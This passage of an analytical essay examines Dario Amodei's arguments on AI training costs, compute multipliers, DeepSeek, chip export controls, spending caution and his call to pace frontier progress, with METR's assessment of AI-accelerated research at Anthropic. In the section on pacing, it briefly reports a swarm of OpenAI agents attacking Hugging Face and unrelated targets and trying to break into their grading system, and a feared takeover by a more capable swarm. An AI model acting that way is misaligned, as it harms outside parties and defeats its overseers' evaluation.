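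The model leaves out two effects, one that encourages spending and one that discourages it. Multipliers usually make an AI model cheaper to run as well as to train, which brings in customers and raises the value of a step. Amodei's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much. But rivals find multipliers too, and competition can make the developer pass the savings on to customers, which gives it less reason to spend.

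Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches a similar condition for the economy as a whole. Cheaper AI raises the share of income spent on AI if buyers readily substitute it for other things, such as human labor. Using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it, an effect called the Jevons paradox that people often cite in this context. This does not always happen, according to the essay, since better fuel economy in cars tends to cut costs without increasing total fuel use much. Spending on computing infrastructure grew to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000 as computers became cheaper, then fell as a share of the economy. AI could follow the same path if most people already have a chatbot that is good enough.

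The type of multiplier matters too. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. This helps other companies catch up, but the leader can't use it to go beyond its own best model. Other innovations work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM as compute increased. Such innovations make the scaling curve steeper as well as shifting it, so they strengthen the case for a bigger budget.

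Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. These trends fit Amodei's claim, but they don't show that cheaper training caused the increase. Anthropic also raised more money and gained customers, whose use of its models takes compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes rising spending across the industry to usage growing faster than costs fall.

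### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

Amodei made the argument in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that seemed to have made expensive training unnecessary. Its pretrained model V3 came close to leading American models on some important tasks and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17 percent.

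Amodei replied that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". If costs fall 4x a year, a model as good as last year's should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than the American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so its expected cost was eight times lower than theirs. A $6 million run would fit the trend if theirs had cost about $48 million a year earlier. He put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", so V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted.

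Of these inputs, only the $6 million was public, and Amodei took it at face value. The 4x is his guess. He called the factor of two "quite generous" to DeepSeek, but SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts V3 almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks. Without that factor, the matching cost falls to $24 million. He also compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older, so the gap was less than a full year of progress. At 4x a year, with the factor of two restored, that gap gives $27–38 million. All these results fit Amodei's loose phrase "a few $10M's".

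The calculation is good evidence against the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions, but it can't show whether V3 was slightly ahead of the trend or behind it. At Ho's later guess of 10x a year, the matching cost would be $120 million, and V3 would look well behind the trend.

The popular claim also compared one training run with the spending of whole companies. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek's figure is 2,788,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. It covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. That many chips could supply the hours for the final run in two and a half days. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly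 different" from that of American AI companies, though this also depends on the reported number of chips.

### The crossover point

R1 was different because reinforcement learning for reasoning was still at the cheap end of its own scaling curve. Amodei guessed that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". This is consistent with DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*, which put the training cost at $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of V3. Amodei described a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they started with a strong pretrained model. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the curve and the cost of keeping up rose.

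Nearly two years later, several companies can still do it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far models that anyone can download trail the best proprietary ones. For each release, it counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high. R1 was 130 days behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November 2026, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. The best open-weight model is thus no further behind than R1 was, although proprietary developers may have stronger models they haven't released.

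Other measures are less favorable to the followers. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which fits Amodei's view that the moment was unusual. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than the four-month average Epoch AI reports for general capability in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists closed models in the first four places of one index on September 1, followed by four open ones.

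A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot of money. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that spending, hardware and algorithms together raise effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) about tenfold a year. At that pace, four months is a third of a capability step. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". If so, leading developers have a reason to keep raising their budgets even when cheaper competitors are close behind. Amodei was probably right that the frontier would become more expensive, but he underestimated how well other companies would keep up.

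### The case for chip export controls

Amodei used the reinvestment claim to defend American limits on chip sales to China. If companies reinvest what they save when training gets cheaper, the best models will keep taking as many chips as companies can afford, and the country with more chips will stay ahead. Otherwise, a country with few chips could eventually train a model as good as anyone's. He expected powerful AI to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many chips. Anthropic also stands to gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

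RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) supports part of this reasoning: American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train more powerful models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) takes the opposing view that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. In Amodei's terms, a shortage of chips would lead them to find more compute multipliers. He denied that this explained DeepSeek's success, because he thought the company had not faced a much greater chip shortage than its American rivals. But that also makes DeepSeek a poor test of the controls' effects. The small gap between Kimi and the leading models in late 2026 suggests that any advantage from having more chips has so far been modest.

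## How much to spend and how fast to advance

Although Amodei places a high value on each capability gain, he argued to Patel in February 2026 that a company should stop well short of devoting all its compute to training, because returns are log-linear and each extra dollar buys less capability than the last. He also argued that a company should buy less compute than its most optimistic forecast would justify. Seven months later, he called for limits on the speed of progress as well, for safety reasons.

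### Training or inference

Amodei illustrated the first point with round numbers that he said were not Anthropic's. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference (running finished models for customers). The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit after paying for all its compute.

Patel asked why the company wouldn't put more than half into training if AI was advancing so fast. Amodei replied that raising the share to 70 percent would cost another $20 billion and multiply training compute by only 1.4. That is about 0.15 of a capability step (log₁₀ 1.4 ≈ 0.146), or 3 points on his illustrative curve, which gains 20 points per step. At his ratio of revenue to inference, the same $20 billion would have supported $60 billion of sales. Losing those sales would turn the $50 billion profit into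 a $10 billion loss. He suggested that the money might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

The same arithmetic explains why he expects companies to avoid both extremes. Raising the training share from 5 to 50 percent costs $45 billion and gains a full step, while raising it from 50 to 95 percent costs another $45 billion and gains 0.28 of a step. Commercial pressure also discourages both extremes, since a company that never trains a new model loses its customers, and one that serves nobody can't raise money for next year's compute.

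Amodei called the 50 percent share only a "stylized fact", and none of this shows that it is the right one. In his example, moving to 70 percent pays off if 0.146 of a step is worth more than $60 billion, or about $410 billion for a full step. Amodei stressed that he meant the returns once a company was already spending $50 billion a year. Patel replied that even diminishing returns "on a genius could be quite high", so their disagreement is again about what a step is worth.

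Amodei attributes the industry's losses to training budgets that are still growing. If a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, it has made $2 billion over its life. But the company still loses money this year if it spends $10 billion training the next model. He expects the losses to end when training budgets level off, because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10 or 20 percent. Patel objected that a company without the best model would lose its profit margin within months, so the next model is a normal cost of staying in business.

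### The risk of buying too early

A company has to reserve data centers a year or two ahead, before it knows what it will earn. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue after growing tenfold a year. Two more years of that growth would raise annualized revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that forecast and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy.

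This example leaves less room for error than his own profit model, in which revenue is one and a half times the cost of compute. A company that followed that model and expected $1 trillion in revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute, which it could still pay for if revenue were only $800 billion. But its forecast could easily be off by much more. Revenue would reach $250 billion with fivefold growth instead of tenfold, or $100 billion if tenfold growth started a year late. Neither would cover the cost, and he assumed that the commitment would last five years. He prefers to risk buying too little compute, which means turning customers away and limiting research, because buying too much can destroy the company.

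Patel thought this caution didn't fit Amodei's forecasts. Amodei expected a country of geniuses in a datacenter within one to three years. Patel said he would gladly buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real one, since people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. He argued that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI if established companies were slow to hire them. He thought Amodei was spending more like someone who expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away.

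Amodei replied that the revenue would arrive later than the technology. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the drugs, and COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Large companies also need legal reviews and security changes before they can use a new tool. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought trillions in revenue might follow genius-level AI by one or two years, or possibly five, though he was skeptical of five. He also said that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. The industry might have 300 gigawatts by 2029, at $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $3–4.5 trillion a year in total.

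Slow adoption is a good answer for outside customers, but a weaker one if the geniuses could work on AI itself, because the developer would then be its own customer. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion. On the log-linear curve, the difference is about half a step. Patel replied that it would matter if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of compute.

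### Forecasts and actual spending

In the Fridman interview of November 2024, Amodei guessed that leading developers were training on clusters of chips that cost about $1 billion each. He expected that cost to reach a few billion dollars in 2025, more than $10 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2027. No published figure gives the price of a single cluster, but total spending has risen on a similar scale. Ma reports that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. These budgets cover many data centers and much more than AI training, so they show only that companies can afford a $100 billion cluster.

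Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 allows a closer comparison with what Amodei told Patel. Fortune reported that month that the filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mainly on computing and infrastructure.

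That total fits Amodei's remark to Patel that he could support "hundreds of billions, not trillions", but it is more than 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Spread evenly over five years, the period in his bankruptcy example, it would cost $179 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. At that pace, annualized revenue would exceed $179 billion in about eight months, but growth had already slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, close to the fivefold growth that Amodei said would ruin a company that had planned for tenfold.

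The operating loss doesn't fit his profit model as well. In the model, a company that underestimates demand earns more, because customers use compute it had set aside for research. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it reserved too little compute in advance and had to buy more at high prices. Buying too little may cost more than the model implies, though it is still far less dangerous than owing trillions.

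### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and also tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

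He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
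- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

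In the essay, Amodei changes his view of how fast AI should advance but not of how much each capability gain is worth. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The high value of a gain explains part of the danger, since a model that can do more good can usually do more harm. The price of training doesn't reflect the risk of moving fast. If two companies pay the same for the same gain, the one that reaches it faster creates more risk because its safety researchers have less time. Slowing down delays the benefits, but he now thinks that delay is worth accepting. In 2024 he expected diminishing returns to intelligence to limit the effect of AI that builds better AI, but by September 2026 such AI was his first reason for alarm.

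Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, or seeking rules that favor itself. His plan does offer the company some protection. He says coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals most to a company that already has one. Anthropic had also said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. The article said that was "obviously not going to happen". Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would only change who leads. That may be true, but the condition leaves Anthropic free to keep advancing while its chief executive calls for everyone to slow down.

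The charge of inconsistency grew stronger on November 5, when Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure can't show that Amodei broke a promise, because most of that year came before the essay and he had not promised a slower pace. The company did begin to carry out the first step, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

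### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled came from METR itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers working inside the company between August 12 and October 29. The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

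The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Rate compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x–2.8x) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1x–2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
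| Overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |

On the illustrative curve, 10 points a year would become about 20. Brinsa notes that the 95 percent interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase. The finding applies to well-specified tasks with results a computer can grade, and provides little evidence about open-ended work.

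METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One candidate is the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models.

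Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a real compute multiplier would be valuable to a rival, but the redactions mean the public must trust METR's judgment.

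Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was acting on Amodei's essay.

### When AI improves the curve

On Amodei's scaling curve, capability depends on log₁₀(mC), where m is the compute multiplier and C is the training compute, so capability rises over time as either m or C grows. If AI helps researchers increase m, then m depends partly on how capable existing models are. A forecast based only on planned compute leaves out this effect.

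Suppose compute (C) and the multiplier (m) each used to grow threefold a year, so their product grew ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale means squaring that factor, to 81. If compute still grows threefold, the multiplier has to grow 27-fold a year, which is three times as fast as before on the logarithmic scale because 27 is 3 cubed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same argument in less extreme terms: doubling the overall pace requires multipliers to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The calculation assumes that the benchmark index rises evenly with the logarithm of mC. If it doesn't, the index could show a doubling with a much smaller change in m.

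Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally. On that assumption, discovering multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speed-up. She raises this to about 10 because easy discoveries run out. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

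If better models find multipliers faster, progress could keep accelerating, because those multipliers produce better models in turn. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But discoveries get harder, and AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. One year of faster progress is too little evidence to tell whether the gains from better models will outweigh the growing difficulty of discoveries.

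This also complicates Amodei's argument about the extra $20 billion. Spending it on a larger training run gives 1.4 times the compute. A company could instead use it to run AI researchers and their experiments. If they found a multiplier greater than 1.4x, the gain would be larger and carry over to later models. Research then becomes a third option alongside training and serving customers, and the case for buying more compute is stronger than the simple log-linear calculation suggests.

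### Anthropic's statements on acceleration

Anthropic's official estimates of AI's effect on its research rose during 2026. In April, in the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. In June, it wrote in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it did not observe "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". In its public Risk Report in August, it described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were losing their ability to measure improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites later cards with estimates of at least 1.5x for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x for a Haiku model.

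According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, a doubling of the earlier pace, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

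In June, the news site Mashable contrasted the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards with Amodei's claim that scaling laws predict an "exponential" increase in capabilities, as 林 (2026) recounts in *AI指數級成長？*. But Amodei was describing how capability responds to more compute, while the cards dealt with whether AI was speeding up the research. The cards don't refute him, because capability could rise steadily with compute even if humans made every discovery.

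Amodei's September essay addresses the same question as the cards, since he attributes faster progress mainly to AI. His claim is stronger than the June card's, but both can be true if AI's contribution grew over the summer or if AI had already sped up research by less than a factor of two.
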